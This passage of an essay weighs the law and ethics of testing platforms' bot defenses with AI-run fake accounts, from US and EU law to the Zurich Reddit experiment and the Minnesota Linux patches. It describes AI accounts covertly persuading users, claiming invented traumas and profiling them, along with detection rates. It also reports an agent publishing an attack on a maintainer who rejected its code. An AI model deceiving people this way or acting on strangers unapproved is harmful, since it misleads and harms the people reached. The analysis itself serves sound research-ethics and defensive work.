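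The case of hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit, offers limited reassurance to live testers. In April 2022, the Ninth Circuit held that the CFAA probably does not reach pages that anyone can read without logging in, a ruling researchers often cite. In November, a trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and by using contractors who created false identities there. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment the following month. A live tester uses false accounts behind a login, so the November ruling is closer to her situation than the April one.

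A researcher's legal risk increases if a platform directly orders her to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. Power Ventures had its own users' permission to enter their accounts, but that was not enough once Facebook had refused. The Supreme Court did not overrule this decision in *Van Buren*, and how consistent the two rulings are remains uncertain.

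### Who is responsible for what an AI agent does?

Amazon relied on *Power Ventures* when it sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site. In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" of a CFAA violation and barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit suspended her order during the appeal.

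On August 4, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order, becoming the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents and the CFAA (Wilson Sonsini, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision*, 2026). According to Rijo's *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (2026), the court reasoned that the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the assistant is only a tool. Comet runs on the user's own machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

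On September 10, the appeals court denied Amazon's request to reconsider its ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the trial court, where Amazon can still pursue other claims.

This ruling protects the maker of an agent more than the person who runs it. If a researcher directs fifty agents from her own computer, then by the same logic she, rather than the software, is accessing the platform. The judges added that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026) stresses in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges limited the holding to the facts before them. In comments on McCarthy's post, Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring computer-access claims against its users.

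The opinion gives users some reassurance. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary people criminals for using an agent, and they cited the rule that courts should read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favor. But a shopper who sends an agent into her own account is a more sympathetic defendant than a researcher who has created fifty fake users. The judges also left open what happens if an agent runs on the AI company's servers and contacts the platform from there.

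### Data protection and computer misuse in Europe

In Europe, a researcher can break the law even if the platform doesn't object to her test. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including a public post with a username. It gives extra protection to data that reveal political opinions. It also applies to researchers outside Europe if they monitor the behavior of people in the EU.

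The GDPR has special provisions for research, so a researcher can usually comply with it by planning ahead. She needs a legal basis for using the data, must collect no more than she needs, and must protect what she keeps, for example by replacing names with codes. She must normally tell people that she holds their data, unless she did not collect it from them directly and telling them would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research.

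AI agents make compliance harder because an agent sends whatever it reads to the model that runs it. If a US company hosts the model, strangers' posts leave Europe, and the researcher needs a contract with that company and a lawful basis for the transfer. Limiting the agents' accounts to replying to one another reduces the problem but doesn't remove it if the agents also read a public feed.

British law is a greater worry, because the Computer Misuse Act is a criminal statute with no defense for research. It treats access as unauthorized if the person entitled to control it has not consented to access "of the kind in question". In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent a former employer about five million emails. The High Court held that the owner of a mail system consents to receiving ordinary emails, but not to ones sent to disrupt it. A prosecutor could argue that X consents to accounts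 for real people, but not to test accounts. No British court seems to have decided this, and a few dozen bland accounts would not disrupt the site. Still, the basic offense carries up to two years in prison, so a university's lawyers would probably hesitate.

### Impersonation, bots and elections

Laws against online deception mostly depend on what the accounts post and why, so a careful tester can usually avoid breaking them. California makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. That law does not cover invented personas, but it might cover a persona that uses a real person's name and photograph.

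California also prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote, but posts about cooking do neither. The EU's AI Act has broader rules on telling people they are dealing with a machine. These rules apply mainly to companies that supply AI systems, though a researcher who built her own conversational agent might count as a supplier.

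The risk rises sharply if a test involves an election. Douglass Mackey, an American who posted false instructions in 2016 telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message, was convicted in 2023 of conspiring against voters' rights. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2025 because the evidence did not prove that he had joined a conspiracy. That ruling would do little to protect a research team that had planned its posts together.

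Newer laws on election deepfakes have fared badly in court. California's AB 2655 placed duties on platforms rather than on people who post, so it would not have applied directly to a researcher. A federal judge blocked it in August 2025, and the state appealed, according to Cahill (2026), the law firm that represented X in the case. A companion law did apply to people who distributed deceptive election material, but the same judge struck it down later that month.

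### A second permission

A researcher who uses AI agents also needs a model to run them, and the major AI companies have their own rules against deception. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit the use of their models for covert influence campaigns. Google forbids users of its AI products from passing off machine-made content as human to deceive people. Even if X agreed to a test, the researcher could still breach her contract with the AI company, and the AI company's consent would not bind X.

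The safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues proposed protects people who look for flaws in an AI model, so it would not cover a researcher who uses a model to look for flaws in a platform. She would need an exception to the model provider's ban on deceptive use. Google says it may make exceptions for scientific purposes or where the public benefit outweighs the harm, but it decides when they apply.

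If a researcher doesn't have the AI company's permission, the company might mistake her for a real manipulator and close her account, perhaps along with her whole lab's access. OpenAI publishes reports on influence operations that it has shut down, and it has shared information about them with other companies. If it told X about the test accounts, X would remove them because of the tip rather than its own detection, and the measured catch rate would be too high. The researcher would therefore need the AI company to agree not to tell X about the accounts, as well as to permit the test.

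Sometimes the same company controls permission to test the platform and permission to use the AI model. Google owns YouTube and makes the Gemini models, and Meta also develops its own models. A researcher who wanted to test YouTube with Gemini would have to tell Google about the test before it began, but could avoid this by using another company's model.

Researchers can avoid some of this risk by using models they download and run themselves. DeepSeek released its R1 model under a license that places no limits on deceptive use, but the license for Meta's Llama models prohibits generating fake online engagement and presenting the output as human. A test with a downloaded model would show only how a platform handles accounts run by that model. The result would still be useful, because manipulators can download the same model.

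### Fifty harmless accounts

Suppose a researcher at a US university opens fifty accounts on X without asking the company. AI agents run them from her own computer for a month under invented names. The agents post about cooking and the weather and reply only to one another.

| Legal question | Likely answer | How settled is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Has she broken X's terms? | Yes, by running coordinated false accounts | Settled |
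| Can X suspend the accounts, and her own? | Yes | Settled |
| Does she owe X's preset damages? | No, unless the accounts view over a million posts in a day | Clear from the wording |
| Does she owe X for advertising lost after she publishes? | Probably not | One trial ruling, now on appeal |
| Does she owe X for the cost of tracing the accounts? | Possibly a modest sum | Unsettled |
| Who is accessing X, she or the AI company? | She is | Decided in the western states, on similar facts |
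| Will federal prosecutors charge her merely for breaking the terms? | No | Settled while the Justice Department keeps its policy |
| Does the CFAA apply once X tells her to stop? | Quite possibly | Unsettled since *Van Buren* |
| Do impersonation or bot laws apply? | Probably not, given the content | Fairly settled |
| Has she broken the AI company's terms? | Probably, if they ban deceptive accounts | Depends on the company |

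The table leaves out a problem that arises during the test. X will probably suspend some of the accounts, which is what she wants to measure, while the others are still running. It is unclear whether each suspension bars her from the platform or only closes that account. X could argue that she knew from the first suspension that she was unwelcome. She could reply that an automatic notice to an invented cook is not a clear order to a known person, and that the remaining accounts had been open all along. Her reply would be much weaker if she had replaced the suspended accounts, so she should set the number of accounts at the start and add no new ones.

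A cease-and-desist letter would remove most of this ambiguity, and she would be wise to stop as soon as she received one. X can send one only once it knows who she is. If she tells X after the month is over, the letter will come too late to affect her results, but it could prevent her from repeating the test to see whether X had improved.

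## Whose consent is needed when a test reaches real people?

Most of the legal risks of a live test exist even if the test accounts talk only to one another. Once the accounts talk to strangers, the researcher also has the ethical problem of deceiving people who never agreed to take part. The best-documented example is the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit. Most of the ethicists who commented on it thought the researchers should have asked permission first, though they differed on whom to ask.

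### The Zurich experiment

Members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the reply that persuaded them, which gives researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion. From November 2024 to March 2025, the Zurich team replied to these posts from AI-run accounts without disclosing that AI had written the replies.

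The team's abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes an experiment that compared three kinds of reply, assigned to posts at random. For generic replies, the AI models saw only the post. For personalized replies, another model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments. For "community aligned" replies, the team used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. A researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content.

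The instructions for guessing users' traits included a false statement that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. "Do chatbots have better ethics than universities?" asked Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open Access Journals, quoted in Coleman's *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*.

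Many of the accounts claimed identities and experiences that no AI model has. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another wrote "as a Black man" criticizing Black Lives Matter, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces all three comments. With Reddit's permission, the forum's moderators later released an archive of the AI-written comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used an AI model to classify 1,532 of them and found that 43% claimed some identity and 65% appealed to personal experience. Their categories cover ordinary jobs as well as trauma, so the 43% doesn't measure how many comments posed as victims.

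The team wrote in its abstract that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the university described a more guarded response. The committee reviewed the project in April 2024 as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarization. It called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging", according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). It advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding, and the team ran the study without telling anyone on Reddit, breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI.

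The committee may also have reviewed a milder study than the one the team ran. According to *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025), the committee had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers never sought approval to tailor replies to users' inferred traits.

### What the results are worth

Personalized replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17%, and community-aligned ones 9%. The figure for human replies was about 3%.

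These rates come from only 478 of the 1,061 posts the team replied to, because it dropped every post that someone later deleted. This could bias the results in either direction. The forum expects authors to answer challengers within three hours. If moderators removed posts whose authors had lost interest, the remaining authors would be unusually engaged and perhaps readier to award deltas. But some authors may have deleted their posts because a reply had embarrassed them, and dropping those posts would make the AI look less persuasive than it was. The team did not report whether it had also dropped deleted posts from the human baseline.

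The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a broader count of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, which lowers the rate to about 8%. That is still more than twice the human baseline, but the two are not strictly comparable because the baseline covers only direct replies to a post. The AI accounts probably outperformed the average human on the forum, but by a smaller margin than in the headline figures. Alpert and Adams also point out that some of the users the AI accounts persuaded may have been bots themselves.

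The comparison between personalized and generic replies matters more for the ethics. Their results differ by about one percentage point, with 95% confidence intervals (13% to 25% and 12% to 23%) that overlap almost entirely. Profiling users was among the most intrusive parts of the experiment, and it produced no measurable benefit. The researchers could not have known this beforehand, but they could have tested generic replies first.

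The result most relevant to platform defenses came out only after the experiment. The team told forum members that Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of its initial 34 accounts within two weeks, hiding their posts from everyone else (Ho, 2025, *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*). That is a catch rate of 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 78%. A Reddit spokesperson also said the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

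Reddit's filters caught 21 of the study's 34 AI accounts, and the other 13 kept posting for months. This is the closest public figure to a detection rate for AI accounts that argue with real people, but the study was not designed to measure detection. Reddit has not explained why its filters caught the 21 accounts, and they may have reacted to something other than AI writing.

In their abstract, the researchers instead stressed that forum members had never suspected AI, and suggested that networks of AI accounts could therefore blend into online communities. They did not mention the 21 accounts that Reddit had blocked. Members could see only the accounts that got past Reddit's filters, so their failure to notice is weak evidence about Reddit's defenses as a whole.

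### Disclosure and its aftermath

The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, after they had finished collecting data. The moderators told the community on April 26.

The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules but defended the experiment. They argued that people behave differently if they know someone may be trying to persuade them, so a study with consent could not show what a real manipulator might achieve. They also thought the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Their surviving accounts together posted about 10 to 15 times a day, which they called negligible in a forum with 7,000 daily posts.

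The moderators replied that they would have refused permission. They do not object to research in general, but they would not accept researchers manipulating members instead of observing them. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes one moderator as saying they were "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers" who approach them beforehand. Another moderator, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that he felt violated, though he thought the researchers meant well and were right about the dangers of AI.

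Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned all the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. It also said it was stepping up efforts to verify that users are human, according to Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025). The researchers justified the experiment partly as a warning to platforms, but it may therefore have made the next outside test harder to run.

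The university at first defended the study, telling the moderators who had complained that the risks were minimal and the insights too important to suppress, though it gave the lead researcher a formal warning. As criticism grew, the researchers issued a fuller apology, decided not to publish, and permanently stopped using the data. The ethics committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. The local data protection commissioner told Swissinfo that she was concerned about the apparent profiling of users and had yet to work out whether to investigate the university or individual researchers.

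Researchers who depend on access to platforms were among the harshest critics. In the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), four of them call the experiment unethical and warn that companies use such failures as an excuse to restrict research. Their criticism is somewhat more credible because they had more reason than most to defend a fellow researcher.

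### When may researchers deceive people?

Research ethics allows deception in some cases. In the United States, the Common Rule governs federally funded research on people, and many universities apply it more widely. It lets an ethics board waive consent if a study meets certain conditions. The rule did not bind the Zurich team, but it states the usual conditions for a waiver more precisely than most guidance does.

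Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list four conditions:

- the research involves no more than minimal risk to participants;
- the waiver does not harm their rights or welfare;
- the researchers could not practicably do the study without it;
- whenever appropriate, participants receive relevant information afterwards.

A later revision added a condition about identifiable private information, which matters less on Reddit because posts there are public.

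The rule treats a risk as minimal if the expected harm or discomfort is no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life or in routine examinations. The Zurich experiment arguably met this standard, since people lie about themselves on Reddit every day and anyone who posts on r/changemyview is asking for an argument. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said that posing as a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the experiment, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life.

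Hurst's view is more convincing than the university's. One of the accounts described an invented rape in a discussion of sexual violence against men, where real survivors might well have been reading or replying. Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen this if she had been on the committee, but the researchers checked every comment, so they can hardly claim it surprised them.

Harm to the community is harder to fit into the rule, which addresses risks to participants. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University, one of the coalition's four authors, asked whether members would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could work without that trust. Jaidka and Ahmed suggest that future guidelines may have to require researchers to consult communities.

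**Rights and welfare.** The forum's ban on undisclosed AI gave members good reason to expect that they were talking to people. The profiling was a more serious problem. Its targets had posted publicly, but few would have expected a university to use their comments to guess their ethnicity and politics and then tailor its arguments to them. An ethics board could perhaps have approved the generic replies under this condition, but it would have had much more trouble approving the personalized ones.

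The Zurich researchers relied most heavily on the condition that there be **no practicable alternative**, and later work partly supports them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life. For some, the chatbot quietly argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations on average, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. The Zurich team was therefore right to suspect that artificial experiments can misrepresent persuasion in ordinary life.

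But Velez and colleagues got this result with consent. Their participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive information, though not what the chatbot would try to persuade them of. This design cannot fully replace the Zurich one, because participants knowingly used a chatbot rather than arguing with a supposed human in a public forum. Recruitment was also difficult. Invitations to almost five million registered voters produced 4,423 participants, fewer than one in a thousand.

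Other studies have concealed whether a persuader is human. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), consenting participants talked to a person or an AI without being told which. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, researchers told some participants a chatbot was a person, but recruited only people who had said they were willing to take part in deceptive studies.

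People seem willing to give this kind of advance permission. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* reports that 87% of people on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, had agreed to experiments that might deceive them. Many had agreed months earlier, when they signed up, so they were probably not on their guard during the experiment. The Common Rule also exempts some harmless behavioral studies from its usual requirements if participants have agreed beforehand that researchers may mislead them.

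None of these designs reproduces r/changemyview exactly, so whether they are practicable alternatives depends on how much realism a researcher can demand. If a researcher can insist on the exact setting, every alternative will count as impracticable. The moderators' likely refusal also should not count as proof that asking them was impracticable, because the condition would then offer no protection to people who refuse.

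Debriefing means telling people after a study that researchers deceived or observed them, and why. Hurst would have required it as soon as possible, with a chance for people to withdraw their data. The Zurich team left it to the moderators to announce the experiment, so someone who had received an AI reply in November had to wait about five months to find out, and might have missed the announcement. The team could have sent a private message to everyone who wrote one of the 1,061 posts, which would have taken some work but not an unreasonable amount.

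Debriefing may also need to undo the deception's effects. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants whom the AI had tried to mislead received a structured correction before they left. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), researchers told participants who had tried to persuade them and what the right answers were. On a public forum, other users may read a false comment and leave before the correction appears, and researchers cannot identify them all.

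Members of r/changemyview became distressed when they learned of the experiment, but they were angry about what the researchers had done, not about the disclosure. If researchers kept their experiments secret to avoid upsetting people, nobody could hold them to account, and users would have even less reason to trust strangers online.

### The Linux patches

The Zurich researchers accepted that they were experimenting on people, but a researcher running a detection test may record only whether the platform removes an account, and learn nothing about the users who reply to it. Those users might not count as research subjects under the Common Rule, so an ethics board could decide that the test does not need its review.

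Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed patches, or proposed code changes, to the people who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. They did not tell the maintainers that they were testing whether their review would catch the flaws. The researchers consulted their ethics board only afterwards, and it decided that the work was not research on human subjects. The Linux community disagreed, and in April 2021 a leading maintainer banned contributions from the university. The researchers withdrew their paper, and maintainers had to recheck hundreds of the university's earlier patches.

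The board's decision made some sense, because the researchers were studying a review process and not the reviewers' private lives. But the process consisted of people, many of them busy, who spent time on patches that the senders knew were bad. The maintainers were angry even though nobody tried to change their political opinions or guess their ethnicity. A test that doesn't try to persuade anyone is less objectionable, but researchers still need to ask the people who defend the system for consent.

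The *Menlo Report*, the US Department of Homeland Security's 2012 guidance on the ethics of computer research, is more useful here. It keeps the traditional principles of respect for persons, beneficence (weighing benefits against harms) and justice, and adds respect for law and public interest. Researchers following it would also identify everyone with a stake in their work, which for a platform test would include moderators and bystanders as well as research subjects.

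The Minnesota team could also have asked for consent without ruining its test. Companies routinely commission break-ins that only a few managers know about, and the staff respond as they would to a real attack. A senior Linux maintainer could likewise have agreed to the test and made sure no bad code reached users. Researchers testing a forum could confide in one or two of its moderators. But other volunteers might object that a colleague had no right to agree for them, so it would be better if the whole moderating team accepted tests in principle and let a few members handle the details.

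### Can one consent stand in for another?

A live test in a forum can involve consent from the platform, the moderators and the individual users, and each can permit something the others can't.

Reddit could still ban a researcher who had the moderators' permission but not the company's. A platform can't consent on its users' behalf, however. Facebook altered the feeds of more than 689,000 users to study how emotions spread, and published the results in 2014. The experiment caused an outcry even though the company had approved it and defenders argued that its data policy allowed it.

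Some of that outcry may have been misplaced. A post from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015) argues that it can be more ethical to compare two practices without consent than to impose one of them on everybody without testing it. This is a good defense of companies that test changes they would otherwise make on a hunch. It doesn't help the Zurich team much, because without the experiment nobody would have put its fake accounts on the forum.

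The platform's consent matters a great deal in law but less in ethics. Consent rules exist mainly to protect people, and a user telling strangers about a trauma needs that protection more than a large company whose defenses are being tested. Under the Menlo principles, a breach of the company's terms would count against a study, but the public interest could outweigh it. A researcher could therefore be justified in testing a platform that had refused permission, but still be wrong to deceive its users.

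Moderators can speak for a community's rules and purpose. Hurst compares them to school authorities, whose permission researchers need before entering. Moderators can refuse a study, but their permission does not settle whether each member has agreed to take part. Their agreement is still worth having because they know which discussions researchers should avoid and can help reach members after the study.

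Only individual users can agree to be deceived, and a user who posts an opinion can't consent for everyone who reads the replies. Sen and colleagues compare experiments like this to medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers, where researchers must also protect outsiders from infection. A false story in a public thread also spreads to other people, so researchers would still need the moderators' permission even if the user who posted consented.

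Researchers can also ask people outside the study what they think of it. *Ethical Response Survey Preview* (2014) describes a project, begun in 2012, to survey people about experiments before exposing participants to them. An ethics board can use the answers to spot a plan that is likely to cause offense, which might have helped in Zurich. *Stop digital platforms treating people as lab rats* reports research by Straub in which nearly 40% of users valued transparency in social media experiments above any other factor, including the purpose of the research. But a survey only predicts how people will feel, and a favorable result doesn't give researchers permission to deceive people who weren't asked.

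### Detection without persuasion

Unlike a test of persuasion, which needs people whose opinions might change, a test of detection needs only accounts that the platform might catch. If the Zurich team had only wanted to know how well Reddit detects AI accounts, it would have had a rough answer within two weeks, by which time Reddit had blocked 21 of its 34 accounts, and it would not have needed deltas, users' personal histories or invented traumas.

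Researchers can test detection without involving strangers, as the Notre Dame study did on Reddit, but that study's bot held no conversations. Researchers could get closer to real conditions by opening their own forum on the live platform and inviting volunteers who know that some members may be AI. This would test the platform's automated filters on real conversations. But volunteers who expect bots would be more suspicious than ordinary users, and a platform might police a small new forum differently from a large one.

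The table gives a reasonable division of whom to ask, assuming that the platform's permission is needed to avoid breaking its terms.

| What the test accounts do | Moderators' consent | Individual users' consent |
|---|---|---|
| Reply only to one another in a forum the researchers run | Nobody else to ask | Not needed |
| Talk to volunteers in such a forum | Nobody else to ask | Needed in advance, though it need not reveal which accounts are AI |
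| Post bland material in an existing forum | Needed | A waiver is reasonable, with a public notice afterwards |
| Hold harmless conversations with strangers | Needed | A waiver is arguable, with individual debriefing |
| Try to change people's opinions | Needed | Needed in advance |

The need for consent is hardest to judge when the test is a harmless conversation with strangers. If an AI account asks a cooking forum how to rescue a salty soup, the risk to anyone who answers is surely minimal, and asking each person beforehand would make it impossible to measure whether users notice the account is an AI. Yet someone may spend ten minutes writing advice for a cook who doesn't exist. Most people would probably forgive that if the researcher told them promptly and the forum's moderators had agreed to the test. They would have less reason to forgive the fifth such study in a year, so moderators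 would need to know about other tests in their forum before agreeing to a new one.

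## Could manipulators exploit the protection or the findings?

Consent protects the people a test reaches, but it does not stop a manipulator from posing as a tester or from searching a real tester's results for tips. Tests can also do damage by accident, and politicians can misuse research or punish the people who do it. A safe harbor would create some of these dangers, but its conditions might reduce others that already exist.

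### False claims of research

In August 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute asked Facebook to let journalists and researchers create research accounts and collect data automatically for public-interest projects. Ingram's *Should journalists and researchers get a special exemption from Facebook's rules?* quotes Campbell Brown, Facebook's head of news, as conceding that the rules "sometimes get in the way of this work". Facebook refused after several months, saying it could not tell good faith from bad.

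The timing was poor, because the Cambridge Analytica scandal had broken that March. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, had passed Facebook users' data to the consultancy. He had collected it through a personality quiz described as "a research app used by psychologists". Only about 270,000 people installed the quiz, but it also collected data about their friends.

The Kogan case is the best evidence for Facebook's view. Kogan was a real academic, so a check of his credentials would have found nothing wrong. By the time Facebook learned in 2015 that he had passed the data on, no penalty could undo the copying. Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data and accepted their word that they had.

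But Kogan had no research exemption. Facebook said in 2018 that he had obtained the data through channels open to every app developer at the time. It had since stopped most apps from collecting data about users' friends. That change did more to prevent a repeat than turning away researchers could. Cambridge University's ethics panel rejected Kogan's request to use the data for academic work, but only in 2015, after he had collected it for the consultancy.

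The Knight Institute's answer to Facebook relies on US health-privacy law, the research provisions of the GDPR, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms share some data with vetted researchers. Its draft bill would protect projects that meet certain conditions, whoever runs them. Jameel Jaffer, the Institute's director, told Ingram that Facebook would only have to decide whether a project aims to inform the public and protects users, not who counts as a journalist. Under the bill, a researcher sued by a platform would have to prove in court that her project met the conditions. Kogan would have failed because he gave the data to a political consultancy.

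The comparison with medical research is weaker for live tests. A hospital knows who is asking for its records before it releases any, but a manipulator caught by a platform could claim to have been testing it all along.

Claiming to be a researcher would gain a manipulator little if the platform could still remove the accounts, and platforms seldom sue manipulators anyway because many are abroad or hard to identify. The danger is that a manipulator could use the claim to get the other benefits of a technical safe harbor, such as the return of suspended accounts, and to give the press a respectable explanation. A manipulator can invent a study after being caught, but can't easily show that someone trustworthy received the plan before the accounts were opened. A safe harbor should therefore give little weight to claims first made after a suspension.

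In one computer security case, the company that was attacked helped to misuse the research label. In 2016, two hackers stole data on 57 million Uber riders and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. The public did not find out for a year. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

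Uber could tell that the hackers were acting in bad faith, but called them researchers because that suited both sides. A platform and a tester could make a similar private deal to hide an embarrassing result or excuse a favored client's fake accounts, so someone independent of both needs to know what they agreed.

A safe harbor would lead more people to falsely claim to be researchers, because it would give that status a benefit it otherwise lacks. This is the clearest danger that the protection itself would create.

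### What to publish and what to withhold

Even without a safe harbor, researchers already publish tests of platforms, and manipulators could learn from them. Legal protection would add to this risk by encouraging more tests.

Software companies can usually limit the harm from a published flaw by releasing a patch first. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warn against assuming that the same disclosure practices suit AI research. They argue that publication can help attackers or defenders, depending on whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, whether they can use it, and whether defenders can find and distribute a fix.

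Weaknesses in a platform's defenses may be hard to fix, since stricter filters also lock out real people. If a carefully run fake account looks just like a quiet new user's, the weakness could last for years, and a published description would stay useful to manipulators for as long.

In another respect, the results of manipulation tests are safer to publish than software flaws, because a convincing demonstration of a software flaw is often a working attack, while a manipulation test produces a statistic. A finding that the platform removed 50 of 200 accounts in a month is alarming enough to put pressure on the company, but it doesn't reveal how to build an account that survives.

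The NATO-accredited center in Riga that buys fake engagement mostly avoids publishing details that would help manipulators. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues publish removal rates, trends and rankings, but refer to the ten sellers by labels such as UK1 and RU1, so the report doesn't advertise them. They also track the price of a fixed basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 1,000 views and 100 followers. In 2025, X was the most expensive platform to manipulate and Bluesky the cheapest. A rising price suggests that manipulation has become harder, although competition between sellers also affects the price.

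A ranking of platforms could lead manipulators to the weakest one, but it probably gives voters and regulators more new information than it gives sellers. Sellers who work across several platforms can already see which accounts survive, and their price lists are public. The report's details of how the team opened its accounts are harder to defend, because readers don't need them to understand the results.

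Statistics that are too detailed can also serve as instructions. If a paper reports that one kind of account survived four times as often as another, manipulators learn which kind to build. The table suggests where different findings should go.

| Finding | Who should receive it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Overall share of accounts removed, with sample size and dates | The public | It reveals no method |
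| Trends, rankings and prices | The public | Sellers know most of this already |
| Whether user reports led to removals | The public | Users can judge whether reporting is worth their time |
| Text of harmless test posts | The public, after the test ends | Others can check that the posts were harmless |
| Names of sellers | Platforms and the police | Publication would advertise them |
| Traits that surviving accounts shared | The platform | Manipulators could copy them |
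| Software, instructions to AI agents and account settings | The platform and a few independent reviewers | Reviewers need them to check the result |

Withholding methods makes a study harder to check, and a platform that dislikes a result can say the test was unrealistic. The NATO center's two conflicting figures for TikTok show that competent teams make mistakes. Independent reviewers would help because they could see the full method without publishing it. Releasing the test posts afterwards also helps. After Reddit's moderators released the Zurich team's AI-written comments, other researchers could count the ones in which the AI claimed a false identity.

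If only the platform receives the details, it may do nothing with them. The researcher would still have some leverage, because she could publish the catch rate on a fixed date whether or not the platform had responded.

### Damage from the test itself

Test content can spread even when a platform's defenses work. In March 2009, hours after the composer Maurice Jarre died, a Dublin student named Shane Fitzgerald added an invented quotation to Jarre's Wikipedia page to see whether journalists would copy it. Wikipedia's editors removed it for lack of a source, which would have counted as a success in a detection test, but newspapers in several countries had already put it in their obituaries. The papers did not notice until Fitzgerald told them about a month later.

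False content can now also spread through chatbots, which may repeat it within days, as they did with the fake video of James Talarico. It may also stay online for a long time if the researcher leaves its removal to the platform. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues posted from four accounts on Bluesky and four on X. Bluesky removed all four and X removed two, but only about two months after the experiment began.

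Researchers can prevent most of this harm by posting only content that wouldn't matter if someone believed it, and by deleting everything afterwards. For example, a fake account posing as a cook could give an opinion of a soup recipe, which would mislead readers only about whose opinion it was. The harm is harder to prevent in tests that need false claims about news, health or elections.

AI agents add the risk that an account will do something its operator never planned. In December 2025, the programmer Rob Pike was furious to receive an unsolicited thank-you email from an agent in AI Village, a public experiment whose organizers had asked several agents to perform random acts of kindness. In February 2026, an agent that had been offering code to open-source projects published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code. The agent's anonymous operator later called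 the project a social experiment.

Neither agent was part of a platform test, and two incidents don't show how often this happens. But both agents could contact strangers, and neither waited for a person to approve what it wrote. A tester can use ordinary software to block messages to accounts outside the test, which is more dependable than telling the agent not to send them. If the test involves strangers, a person can approve each message, but reviewers can misjudge, as when the Zurich team reviewed every comment and still posted an invented story of rape.

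Researchers who buy engagement also give money to manipulators. The payments that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues describe averaged about $23 for each seller. RU1, the seller that experts believed to be in Russia, took in an average of about $10,200 a month, so a payment of that size would have been roughly 0.2% of its monthly income. The sum is trivial, but if a safe harbor led dozens of teams to buy engagement every month, researchers would become a small but steady source of income for sellers.

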